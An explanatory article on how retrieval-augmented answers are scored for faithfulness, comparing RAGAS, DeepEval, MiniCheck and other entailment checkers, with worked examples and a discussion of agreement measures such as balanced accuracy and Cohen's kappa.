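# RAGAS, MiniCheck and the automatic scoring of faithfulness in retrieval-augmented answers

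## What a faithfulness metric is asked to judge

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search system has just fetched. A retriever compares the question with a store of documents, cut into short passages, and returns the closest matches. In the simplest setup, the system pastes those passages into the model's prompt with the question. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, give the usual reasons for adding retrieval: language models produce fluent but false statements, their training goes out of date, and they often lack specialist knowledge. Updating a document store is much cheaper than retraining a model.

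A model with the right passages in its prompt can still go beyond them. It may add something from its training, restate a cautious claim as a certain one, or make something up. A faithfulness metric checks for this automatically. It takes the retrieved text (often called the "context" in papers) and the answer, and returns a number for how much of the answer the text supports.

### Faithfulness, correctness and completeness

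Faithfulness is the extent to which the retrieved text supports an answer's claims. Correctness is whether the answer is true, and completeness is the extent to which it contains what the question calls for. An answer can fail on any one of these and still satisfy the other two.

An answer can be true but unfaithful. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Asked where the band One Direction are from, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave the expected answer, London, and added the Irish town of Mullingar. The addition is true, but nothing in the passage supports it.

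An answer can be faithful and complete but incorrect if the source document is wrong. Suppose a museum's web page gives an opening time of 10:00, but the museum changed it to 11:00 last month. If the model repeats 10:00, a faithfulness metric should still give the answer full marks, because the error is in the page. An answer can also be faithful and correct but incomplete. If a visitor asks when the museum opens and what students pay, and the model gives only the price, the answer is true and well supported but leaves out the opening time.

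Refusals are awkward to judge. "The documents don't cover this" makes no unsupported claim about the world, so in *Orbit AI*, a test of a workplace question-answering system, Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026) treat such a reply as faithful but incorrect when the question did have an answer. Others might call it incomplete.

Published scores don't all follow these distinctions, either. *RAGentA* (2025) follows the scoring of the LiveRAG challenge, a RAG competition, where "correctness" combines how much of the vital information an answer covers with how much of the answer addresses the question. Correctness therefore includes completeness, while faithfulness is scored separately. Over 500 questions, the RAGentA system beat a standard RAG system by 1.1% on correctness and 10.7% on faithfulness, so the two systems would have seemed about the same on correctness alone.

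### Claims, entailment and who gives the verdict

A claim is a single statement from an answer, which a person could judge supported or unsupported. Some tools treat each sentence as a claim, and others first split sentences into smaller statements. A metric tests whether the retrieved text entails each claim. The task of recognising entailment is called natural language inference (NLI).

In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set out the working definition of entailment for a research competition: one text entails another if people would typically infer the second from the first. In the wording that became standard, which the US standards agency NIST repeats in its *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), a human reader of the first text would infer that the second is "most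 likely true". Entailment need not run both ways, so a long passage can entail a short claim without the claim entailing the passage.

This is looser than logical proof. One of the 2005 examples concerns a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The organisers counted "the cardinal died in 1993" as entailed, although he could have survived into 1994. They also let readers use ordinary background knowledge, so a visit to "Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" entails that Peugeot makes cars. But the definition is strict in requiring every part of the claim to follow from the text.

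Reasonable people will disagree about what counts as "most likely", and this limits what any metric can achieve. When Adlakha and colleagues asked two annotators to judge whether a passage supported an answer fully, partially or not at all, the annotators agreed 86.33% of the time.

NLI datasets commonly use three labels: entailment, contradiction, and neutral, which covers claims that the text neither supports nor rules out. Faithfulness needs only two, supported and unsupported, so the neutral claims have to be assigned to one of them. *MiniCheck* (2024) counts them as unsupported, along with contradictions. DeepEval, a widely used evaluation library, penalises only claims that contradict the retrieved text. It can therefore give a high score to an answer with no retrieved text behind it, which has no support under the definition used here. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical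 Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports mean DeepEval faithfulness between 0.893 and 0.902 with real retrieved passages, and 0.978 with no passages, because there was nothing to contradict.

Most faithfulness metrics are reference-free, meaning they don't need a human-written correct answer for comparison. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach because people developing a RAG system usually have no such answers. A reference-free metric therefore compares one text with another, without an independent source of truth.

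The verdict on each claim can come from an LLM judge or an entailment checker. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to give the verdict. RAGAS, the metric of Es and colleagues, uses one and reports the share of an answer's claims judged to be supported. An entailment checker, such as MiniCheck, is usually a much smaller model trained for this one decision. It typically returns a number between 0 and 1, and the claim counts as supported if that number is above a threshold. The two approaches can be combined. The Ragas library's current documentation page, *Faithfulness*, describes a small trained classifier that can replace the judge at the verdict step.

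### The museum example

Suppose the retriever returns this text:

> The museum opens at 10:00 from Tuesday to Sunday. Tickets cost 12 euros; students pay 8 euros. Most galleries are accessible by wheelchair.

And suppose the model answers:

> The museum opens at 10:00 from Tuesday to Sunday. A student ticket costs 8 euros, a third less than the full price. All galleries are wheelchair accessible, and entry is free on the first Sunday.

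One reasonable count gives five claims. The opening hours and the 8-euro student ticket are stated in the text. The discount of a third is not, but it follows from the prices, since 12 − 8 = 4 and 4 is a third of 12. A checker that relies on matching words might reject this claim, though a reader who did the arithmetic would accept it.

The answer changes "most galleries" in the text to "all galleries", and that one word could lead a wheelchair user to a gallery that can only be reached by stairs. The free first Sunday is an invention with no support in the text. It is plausible, since many museums offer something similar, and it may even be true of this one. The text doesn't contradict it, so a metric that looks only for contradictions would let it through.

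That makes three supported claims out of five, a faithfulness of 0.6. A checker that rejected the arithmetic, accepted "all galleries" and got everything else right would also report 0.6, even though two of its five verdicts would be wrong. A serious test of a metric therefore compares its verdicts with people's verdicts claim by claim, as well as comparing the final scores.

### Measures of agreement with people

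Suppose that people have labelled 200 claims and that a metric has judged the same claims, with these invented counts:

| | Metric: supported | Metric: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| People: unsupported | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The detection rate is the share of unsupported claims that the metric flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of supported claims that it flags, here 9 of 180, or 5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims (95%) and the accuracy on unsupported claims (60%), which is 77.5%. A coin toss gets 50% in expectation, and so does any rule that gives every claim the same verdict.

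Papers often report these quantities under other names, which can be misleading. *MiniCheck* codes "supported" as 1 and "unsupported" as 0, which makes supported the positive class. The "true positive rate" is then the share of supported claims that the metric accepts (95% in the table), and the "true negative rate" is the detection rate. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) uses the same convention for valid outputs in general, and reports that LLM judges tend to combine a high true positive rate with a low true negative rate, meaning that they approve most outputs, including invalid ones. Work on safety violations often makes the violation the positive class instead. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention.

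Raw agreement is the share of all claims on which the metric's verdict matches the human one. It is the easiest figure to compute and to misread. In the table it is 183 of 200, or 91.5%. A rule that calls every claim supported without reading anything would agree with people on 180 claims, or 90%. The metric catches most of the unsupported claims and the rule catches none, but their scores differ by only 1.5 percentage points because nine tenths of the claims are supported.

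The share of unsupported claims varies widely across real test sets. In the benchmark that accompanies *MiniCheck*, a collection of human-labelled datasets, it ranges from 10% for one set of news summaries to 77% for a set of model-written reasoning steps. A rule that approves every claim would have 90% raw agreement on the first and 23% on the second, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% on both.

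Labels for RAG answers tend to be lopsided, with most answers marked as supported. In 2023, Adlakha and colleagues' annotators judged 85.3% of answers fully supported when the models were given the right passage. Those models have since been superseded, but the biomedical scores of about 0.9 from 2026, though based on DeepEval's lenient scoring, don't suggest that unsupported claims have become common. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies in which judge and expert agreed between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. It is hard to say whether 83% is good without knowing the mix of labels in each study.

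The choice of measure can determine which judge someone adopts. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges tested on responses of which 8.3% were violations. The first caught 76% of the violations, while the second caught 57% but raised fewer false alarms. The second judge scored higher on plain accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

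Their argument for the first judge is about comparing two systems. The difference a judge measures between them is the true difference multiplied by the judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. With the rates in the table, this factor is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so if one system makes 10 percentage points more unsupported claims than another, the metric will show a gap of about 5.5 points. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as this factor. The argument is convincing for comparing systems, but less so for a product that shows warnings to readers, where false alarms may do more damage than misses. In the table, 9 of the 21 flags are wrong.

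Cohen's kappa tries to repair raw agreement by subtracting the part that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the metric and people assigned their verdicts at random, each keeping their own overall share of "supported". In the table, people label 90% of claims supported and the metric labels 89.5% supported, so $P_e$ = 0.90 × 0.895 + 0.10 × 0.105 = 0.816. With $P_o$ = 0.915, the metric's kappa is about 0.54, compared with exactly 0 for the rule that approves everything.

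Raw agreement and kappa can rank two sets of cases in opposite orders. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers, though it uses "faithful" in a different sense, for whether a model's written reasoning reflects what actually drove its answer. The classifiers agreed 82.3% of the time on one type of case, with a kappa of 0.35, and 80.8% of the time on another, with a kappa of 0.42.

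Researchers disagree about how far to trust kappa when one label is rare. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which applies kappa to hallucination labels, prefers it to accuracy because it stays informative on imbalanced data. Collot and colleagues object that it can fall close to zero even for a judge that handles the rare label well. Kappa does expose the rule that approves everything, but it can also fall simply because the label becomes rarer. If the unsupported share drops from 10% to 2% while the metric's detection rate stays at 60% and its false-alarm rate at 5%, kappa drops from 0.54 to about 0.27.

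In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, the judge Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on one kind of violation and −0.01 on another. The paper attributes such negative scores mostly to the rarity of the violations. A kappa reported without the share of each label is therefore nearly as hard to interpret as a raw percentage of agreement.

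Correlation suits graded scores, such as when each answer has a faithfulness score from the metric and a rating from a person. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman's and Kendall's compare only how the two sets rank the answers. A constant error doesn't affect any of the three, so a metric that scores every answer 0.2 too high can still correlate perfectly with human ratings.

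A high figure on these measures is not enough reason to trust a judge's uncorrected scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined how often such scores lead to a "significant" difference between systems that are equally good. For ratings on a short scale, the risk was highest at levels of agreement conventionally called "almost perfect", and it returned to normal only when agreement rose above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk but did not remove it.

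## How RAGAS computes its faithfulness score

RAGAS computes faithfulness by prompting a general language model twice. The model first splits the answer into short statements, then judges whether the retrieved text supports each one. The score is the share of statements judged to be supported. The method doesn't need training data or access to a model's internals. This mattered in 2023 because some methods for detecting invented content relied on the probabilities a model gives to each word, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not expose them, as Es and colleagues noted.

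### The two prompts

The first prompt contains the question, the answer and a worked example, but not the retrieved text. The instruction is to "create one or more statements from each sentence in the given answer", which aims to break long sentences into shorter assertions. Including the question helps with brief replies, because the model can use it to expand "8 euros" into a checkable statement such as "a student ticket costs 8 euros".

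The second prompt contains the retrieved text and the full list of statements. For each statement, the model writes a brief explanation and then gives a verdict of Yes or No on whether the text supports it. A statement gets a No if the text contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The model then lists the verdicts in order, in a fixed format that a program can read.

If $S$ is the set of statements and $V$ is the set that the judge accepted, the score is

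$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

Every statement counts equally, however much it matters to the reader. An answer with two statements can score only 0, 0.5 or 1.

For the museum answer, the first prompt might produce these five statements:

| Statement | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| The museum opens at 10:00 from Tuesday to Sunday. | Yes |
| A student ticket costs 8 euros. | Yes |
| A student ticket costs a third less than a full-price ticket. | Yes |
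| All galleries are wheelchair accessible. | No |
| Entry is free on the first Sunday. | No |

The score is 3/5 = 0.6. If the judge rejects the third statement because the text never mentions a discount of a third, the score falls to 2/5 = 0.4. If it works out the discount correctly but accepts "all" where the text says "most", the score rises to 4/5 = 0.8. One wrong verdict in a five-statement answer moves the score by 0.2.

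Mistakes in the first step are harder to notice, because the second prompt contains the statements but not the original answer. If the model leaves out the free Sunday, that claim is not checked, and the score becomes 3/4, or 0.75. If the model rewrites "all galleries are wheelchair accessible" as "the galleries are wheelchair accessible", the judge may well accept it. The score also depends on how finely the model splits the sentences. If the opening hour and the opening days were separate statements, the same answer would get 4/6, or 0.67.

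### The test on 50 Wikipedia pages

To test whether the scores matched human judgement, Es and colleagues built a small dataset called WikiEval. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after the training cutoff of the model they used. ChatGPT wrote a question from the introduction of each page and then answered it twice, once with the introduction in its prompt and once without. Two annotators, who could consult the page, chose the more faithful answer in each pair. They agreed in about 95% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

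RAGAS then scored both answers, and the researchers counted how often the higher score went to the answer people had chosen. They compared RAGAS with two simpler methods that also used GPT-3.5. In one, the model gave each answer a faithfulness score from 0 to 10. In the other, it chose between the two answers.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| RAGAS | 0.95 |
| Direct score from 0 to 10 | 0.72 |
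| Direct ranking of the two answers | 0.54 |

With 50 pairs, each pair is worth two percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.98 for RAGAS and from about 0.40 to 0.67 for direct ranking. Direct ranking therefore did no better than a coin toss, as far as this test can show. RAGAS's lead over both alternatives is too large to put down to chance. (It agreed with people less often on the other two qualities it measures, the relevance of the answer and of the retrieved text.)

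The 0.72 for direct scoring is harder to interpret, because the researchers broke ties at random, so a tie counts as correct half the time. If GPT-3.5 had given both answers the same score in 56% of pairs and chosen correctly in all the others, it would still have scored 0.72. The paper doesn't report the number of ties, so some of RAGAS's advantage could come from its finer scale, on which two answers seldom tie.

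### Why choosing between two answers is easier

The two answers in a WikiEval pair were usually very different. GPT-3.5 could copy facts from the page for one answer, but for the other it had no page and could do little but guess or decline, because the question was about something that happened after its training ended. A judge can therefore misjudge many individual claims and still pick the more faithful answer.

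Suppose a judge detects 60% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, as in the invented table of 200 claims. It scores two answers, one with five supported claims and the other with one supported claim and four unsupported ones. The scores average 0.95 for the first answer and 0.51 for the second. If the judge's errors are independent and a coin toss settles ties, it ranks the first answer higher about 96% of the time. So this judge would do about as well on such pairs as RAGAS did on WikiEval, even though it misses two in every five unsupported claims.

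If only one of the second answer's five claims is unsupported, the same judge, with the same error rates, picks the right answer only 73% of the time. This case is closer to comparing two versions of a working RAG system, where both have the right passages and most claims are supported.

Choosing between two answers also uses only the order of their scores, so halving every RAGAS score would leave the 0.95 unchanged. WikiEval therefore doesn't show whether an answer that scores 0.8 has four fifths of its claims supported, or what score an answer should need to pass.

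Later work has tested the verdicts one statement at a time. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the metric in R with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge's faithfulness verdicts had 90–93% raw agreement with people's, but a kappa of at most 0.30.

### How the current library differs from the paper

The Ragas library still uses the 2023 formula. Its documentation gives the example of a question about where and when Einstein was born. The retrieved text describes him as German-born and gives his date of birth as 14 March 1879, while the answer being scored is that he was born in Germany on 20 March. The text supports one of the answer's two claims, the place of birth, so the score is 0.5.

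The prompts have changed. By December 2023 the paper's first author had posted a new version of the second prompt (shahules786, 2023), which presents the task as natural language inference and requires a verdict of 1 or 0. In the current library, the model responds to the second prompt by returning each statement with a reason and a verdict (Ragas, *Modifying prompts in metrics*), so a program no longer has to match verdicts to statements by their order, which could go wrong if the model skipped one.

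Users can rewrite either prompt, add examples from their own field, or have a model translate the examples into another language. The Ragas guide says better prompts could improve accuracy by 10–20%, but gives no data. Rewriting can also change what the metric measures. A sample instruction in the guide, written for a related metric, tells the judge to "only mark as supported if directly stated". If used in the faithfulness metric, this instruction would rule out the museum's discount of a third and lower the score to 0.4.

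The paper used GPT-3.5 throughout, whereas the library leaves the choice of judge to the user. The source code, reproduced in Ragas' *Metrics*, raises an error if a metric needs a language model and the user hasn't supplied one. The documentation uses GPT-4o-mini only as an example. A report of "RAGAS faithfulness 0.85" is therefore hard to compare with another unless both specify the judge, the prompts and the library version.

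HHEM-2.1-Open, a small open classifier from Vectara, can replace the judge at the verdict step. A language model still has to write the statements, so this variant reduces the computation needed for the verdicts but doesn't correct mistakes in the list of statements. Ragas already offered the variant in version 0.1.21. The current documentation shows it only under an older programming interface, which the developers plan to remove in version 1.0, so new projects can't rely on it staying in this form.

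One of the library's examples shows how much a verdict can depend on background knowledge. The question is when the first Super Bowl took place, and the answer is 15 January 1967. The retrieved text gives that date for the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" and never mentions the "Super Bowl". The answer still scores 1.0 because the judge model uses background knowledge to match the two names. The usual definition of entailment allows this. But the model can also use background knowledge to accept claims that the retrieved text doesn't support, and a score of 1.0 doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

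### Answers that produce no statements

If the first prompt returns an empty list, the formula becomes 0/0. The library then gives a warning and returns NaN ("not a number") instead of a score.

Rehman and colleagues point out that a refusal such as "I don't know" contains no factual statements to verify, and that the RAGAS metrics are not designed for such replies, so they excluded unanswerable questions from their test. In practice the outcome may be less predictable, because a model could turn a refusal into a statement such as "the documents do not give a closing time" and send that to the judge.

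How NaN is treated can change a system's average considerably. Suppose a system answers eight questions with a faithfulness of 0.9 each and declines two. Leaving out the refusals gives an average of 0.90, counting them as 0 gives 0.72, and counting them as fully faithful gives 0.92. Leaving them out also lets a system refuse its hardest questions without lowering its faithfulness score.

An empty list can also mean that the tool has failed. In the bug report *Hello,calculate faithfulness Error* (June 2024), a user got the message "No statements were generated from the answer" for a sample in Chinese. Counting the NaN results and reading a few of them is worthwhile before averaging the scores.

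### Other metrics called faithfulness

The RAGAS formula has become a common definition of faithfulness. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the formula simply as "faithfulness", but other libraries use the same name for different quantities.

DeepEval's metric has the most similar appearance. Confident AI, the company that develops DeepEval, defines it as the number of truthful claims divided by the total number of claims. The difference is in what counts as truthful. eyanpen, in *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric* (2026), sets out the steps. A language model extracts facts from the retrieved text and claims from the answer, then marks each claim "yes" if it is consistent with the text, "no" if the text directly contradicts it, and "idk" (I don't know) if the text has no relevant information. By default, only a "no" lowers the score:

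$$\text{DeepEval score} = \frac{\text{all claims} - \text{claims marked "no"}}{\text{all claims}}$$

eyanpen came across the problem while testing a system that answers questions about mobile-network standards. The retriever had returned only tables of contents, with entries such as a section title and a note that it had several subsections. The system nevertheless gave a detailed technical answer. The judge marked all 20 of its claims "idk", and the answer scored a perfect 1.00.

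DeepEval has a setting called `penalize_ambiguous_claims`, off by default, that counts "idk" against the answer and would have reduced that score to 0.00. Turning it on brings the metric much closer to RAGAS, but eyanpen found that the judge also marked some reasonable summaries "idk" because no single passage confirmed them directly, so an answer loses points for those too.

Another DeepEval setting limits how many facts the model extracts from the retrieved text, keeping those it ranks as most important. If the limit is low, a claim could be based on a sentence that was left out of the list of facts. RAGAS doesn't extract facts from the retrieved text and gives the judge the text itself.

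The museum answer shows the size of the differences, assuming a judge that makes no mistakes:

| Metric | What it measures | Museum answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas | Share of claims that the text supports | 0.6 |
| DeepEval, default | Share of claims that the text does not contradict | 0.8 or 1.0 |
| DeepEval, with "idk" penalised | Share of claims marked "yes" | 0.6 |

The default DeepEval score depends on whether "most galleries are accessible" contradicts "all galleries are accessible". It does in everyday speech, where people say "most" when they mean "not all", but not in strict logic. The claim about the free first Sunday doesn't lower the score under either reading.

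*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used the same formula to obtain the score of 0.978 for answers written without retrieved passages. The study compared five retrieval methods on 250 questions, and GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers. All five methods scored lower than no retrieval, and the confidence intervals did not overlap, so someone choosing a system by faithfulness alone would have turned retrieval off. But the answers without retrieval scored only 0.287 for addressing the question, compared with at least 0.658 for those with retrieval.

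The researchers recognised the 0.978 as an artefact of the metric, but they still define faithfulness in their methods section as whether the retrieved text supports every claim, and in their results section as the absence of contradictions. They also conclude from the scores of about 0.9 that their prompt, which told the model to use only the retrieved passages, suppressed hallucination effectively. The scores can't establish that, because an invented claim that the passages never mention would not have lowered them. Under the RAGAS definition, answers with no retrieved text would have scored close to zero.

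The figure of 0.978, rather than exactly 1, is also odd, because under the default formula only a mistaken "no" can lower the score. On average, the judge seems to have found contradictions for about 2% of the claims where there was nothing to contradict.

Some libraries score the answer as a whole instead of computing the share of supported claims. DataRobot gives 1 to an answer that the context fully supports and 0 to any other, so the museum answer would get 0, the same as an entirely invented one. Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* rates the response on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, with a default pass mark of 0.5. It compares the response with the entire conversation, including tool results, so a fact the user mentioned three messages ago can support a claim even if it was never in the retrieved text.

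A single library can have more than one version of a faithfulness metric. Databricks, which lets its customers run Ragas metrics, lists "Faithfulness" and "ResponseGroundedness" separately. It says the first checks whether the output is factually consistent with the retrieved context, and the second whether the response is grounded in the provided context.

Libraries that score a single answer the same way still need a rule for combining scores across answers. Haystack, another toolkit for building RAG systems, extracts statements as RAGAS does, scores each answer, and averages the scores over all questions. An answer with one statement therefore counts as much as an answer with twenty. If the single statement is unsupported and all twenty are supported, the average is 0.5, even though the retrieved text supports 20 of the 21 statements (95%).

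## How MiniCheck and other entailment checkers reach a verdict

An entailment checker learns to judge claims from labelled examples, so its abilities depend heavily on what those examples contain. The earliest checkers learned mostly from pairs of single sentences.

### From sentence pairs to whole documents

Two large collections of sentence pairs, SNLI (2015) and MNLI (2018), supplied much of the early training data. Each pair has a premise, a hypothesis and one of the three NLI labels. Models trained on these pairs came close to human performance on new pairs of the same kind but did badly on documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which off-the-shelf NLI models were 52% accurate at telling whether a summary was consistent with its source, barely better than chance.

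Laban and colleagues blamed the length of the input. In their example, a four-sentence document supports the first two sentences of a summary but not the third. An NLI model assigned an entailment probability of 0.91 when it was given the whole document and the whole summary at once. When it was given one sentence from each at a time, it found no support for the third summary sentence.

SummaC therefore compares every document sentence with every summary sentence. For this example the entailment scores are:

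| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest score in each column (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04) and averages them, which gives 0.67. Because one mistaken high score is enough to make an unsupported sentence appear supported, a second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the scores in a column. It sorts them into 50 bins and converts the counts into one score with a small trained layer. SummaC-Conv reached 74.4% balanced accuracy on six sets of labelled summaries, about 5 points above earlier methods.

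Comparing sentences in pairs can miss support that is spread across several sentences. Suppose one sentence says that a museum owns 800 paintings and the next says that it displays half of them. Together they support the claim that the museum displays 400 paintings, but neither does so alone, so every entry in that claim's column could be close to zero.

AlignScore, a checker from 2023, reads longer stretches of text. It splits the document at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 350 words and scores each answer sentence against every chunk. As in the simpler SummaC, each sentence keeps its highest score, and the final score is the average of these. AlignScore was trained to produce a single score for how well one text supports another, using 4.7 million examples from NLI, question answering, fact verification, summarisation and other tasks. A chunk can hold both sentences about the paintings,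 but the model still has to combine them, and few of the available training examples required that.

### MiniCheck's decision rule

MiniCheck, released in 2024, is a family of three small models that share a decision rule and 14,000 synthetic training examples. The best one has 770 million parameters and is fine-tuned from Flan-T5, an open language model from Google. Given a document $D$ and a claim $c$, it is trained to output "1" if the document supports the claim and "0" if it doesn't. The score $M(D, c)$ is the probability it assigns to "1".

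A claim here is normally one sentence of the answer. If there are several documents, the claim counts as supported when

$$\max_j M(D_j, c) > 0.5$$

so one supporting document is enough. The Flan-T5 version reads about 500 words at a time and splits longer documents into chunks, which can separate two sentences that a claim needs together.

The rule assumes that no claim depends on two documents at once. If one retrieved passage gives a museum's opening time and another gives the student price, the sentence "Students can get in from 10:00 for 8 euros" might score 0.3 against the first and 0.2 against the second. The maximum is 0.3, so MiniCheck rejects a sentence that the two passages jointly support. Joining the passages into one document avoids this. *MiniCheck* mentions the option, although the researchers did not find it necessary on their test data. In a RAG system, where the answering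 model receives all the passages together, joining them seems the safer default.

Taking the maximum score also hides disagreement between pages. If an old page gives the opening time as 10:00 and a newer one gives 11:00, a claim that states either time will pass.

The researchers merged contradicted and neutral claims into a single "unsupported" category, partly because contradictions were rare in their benchmark. A low score can therefore mean that the document contradicts the claim or that it never mentions the subject.

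The threshold of 0.5 is the midpoint of the range. Earlier researchers often chose a different threshold for each test set, using labelled examples from that set. The MiniCheck researchers used one threshold throughout, because someone checking a new kind of text may not have any labelled examples. They also note that most checkers return scores near the ends of the range, so a small change in the threshold makes little difference.

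### Writing documents to fit a claim

To teach a model to combine sentences, the researchers needed documents that spread the support for a claim across several sentences, and near-identical documents that lacked that support. Human labelling at that scale would have been expensive, and using GPT-4 to label long documents would have copied its mistakes into the training data. Their first method, claim-to-document, avoids both problems by starting with a claim and generating a document around it, so the label is largely known in advance.

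The following invented example shows the steps. The claim is "The museum opened in 1950 and displays 400 paintings." GPT-3.5 splits it into two facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination:

- For the opening year: "The museum opened one year after the town hall." "The town hall opened in 1949."
- For the paintings: "The museum owns 800 paintings." "It displays half of its paintings."

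GPT-4 then writes a short news-style article that includes all four sentences in its own words without stating the conclusions. This article supports the claim. To get one that doesn't, GPT-4 writes a new article with one of the four sentences left out. The researchers also paired each article with shorter claims made from the individual facts, which gives a set of examples like this:

| Sentences in the article | Opened in 1950 and displays 400 paintings | Opened in 1950 | Displays 400 paintings |
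|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| All except "It displays half of its paintings" | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| All except "The town hall opened in 1949" | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |

Each claim appears with both labels, so a model can't learn to label claims by how plausible they sound. It also can't rely on shared words, because all three articles mention the museum and its paintings. It has to check each fact and detect when half of the evidence is missing.

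Leaving out a sentence doesn't always remove the support, since the remaining sentences may imply the missing one. GPT-4 therefore checked the fact against the remaining text, which was much shorter than the full article and so easier to judge. The claim still had support in 53% of cases, and the researchers discarded those articles.

### Removing sentences from real articles

The second method, document-to-claim, starts from about 300 real news articles, which are less tidy than articles written to order. The researchers cut each article into three chunks and had GPT-4 summarise each chunk in one sentence, which became the claim. They then deleted the chunk's sentences one at a time. After each deletion, GPT-4 checked every fact in the claim against the remaining text, and the claim kept the label "supported" only if the text supported all of them. The researchers also tested each claim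 against the article's other two chunks, where the same information might appear in different words.

One published example comes from an article about the 2023 Hollywood strikes. One sentence puts the loss from three delayed films at perhaps $400 million, and another says other films could have brought in $100 million or more. GPT-4's summary gives a potential cost of $500 million, so a checker has to find both figures and add them. The example is labelled "supported", even though the summary seems to attach the loss to 2024 and the article counts it against the 2023 total.

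Such doubtful labels were fairly common. Three of the researchers labelled 40 examples from each method without seeing the automatic labels, then settled their disagreements. The automatic labels matched the agreed labels for 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the document-to-claim examples. Individually, the three researchers averaged 85% and 88%. Careful readers differ on many of the disputed cases. In one, the claim says that a couple married in a Scottish village, but the passage only places them there after the wedding.

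The two methods supplied 7,000 examples each. For the Flan-T5 model, the researchers added 21,000 examples from ANLI, an NLI collection whose human writers tried to fool existing models, and kept only those that had succeeded. They trained the model on the document-to-claim examples last, which worked better than mixing all the examples, possibly because those documents are closest to the ones it would process in use.

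Simpler ways of generating data worked much less well. In one comparison, GPT-4 introduced small factual errors into accurate summaries, a common way to produce unsupported claims. A model trained on the resulting data did worse than chance on unseen claim-to-document examples. It had presumably learned to spot altered details, which doesn't help when the claim is unchanged but the evidence for it is missing.

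### LLM-AggreFact and the results in 2024

To test MiniCheck, the researchers brought together ten existing sets of claims with human labels and called the collection LLM-AggreFact. Most of the claims come from language models, and none contain errors that someone inserted on purpose. "Partially supported" counts as unsupported. The maintainers later added an eleventh set, RAGTruth, as their page *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains. The test portion now looks like this, using the counts in Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*:

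| Dataset | Source of the claims | Claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite | 358 | 69% |
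| REVEAL | Steps in models' written reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from models' answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to specialists' questions | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 41% |
| RAGTruth | Text that models wrote from supplied documents | 16,371 | 8% |

A checker's overall score is the unweighted mean of its balanced accuracy on each dataset. RAGTruth contains 56% of the claims but contributes one eleventh of the score, the same as WiCE with its 358 claims. The mean is therefore a reasonable guide to how well a checker performs on varied text, but not to its accuracy on any one kind, since results differ widely between datasets.

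The 2024 results cover the original ten datasets. The last column shows what happened when the researchers chose the best threshold for each dataset using separate labelled examples:

| Checker | Parameters | One fixed threshold | Tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simpler version | 60 million | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| SummaC-Conv | 60 million | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% | 72.2% |
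| AlignScore with MiniCheck's 14,000 examples | 355 million | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Flan-T5 with the ANLI examples only | 770 million | 59.9% | 69.1% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 770 million | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4, prompted | not public | 75.3% | not tested |

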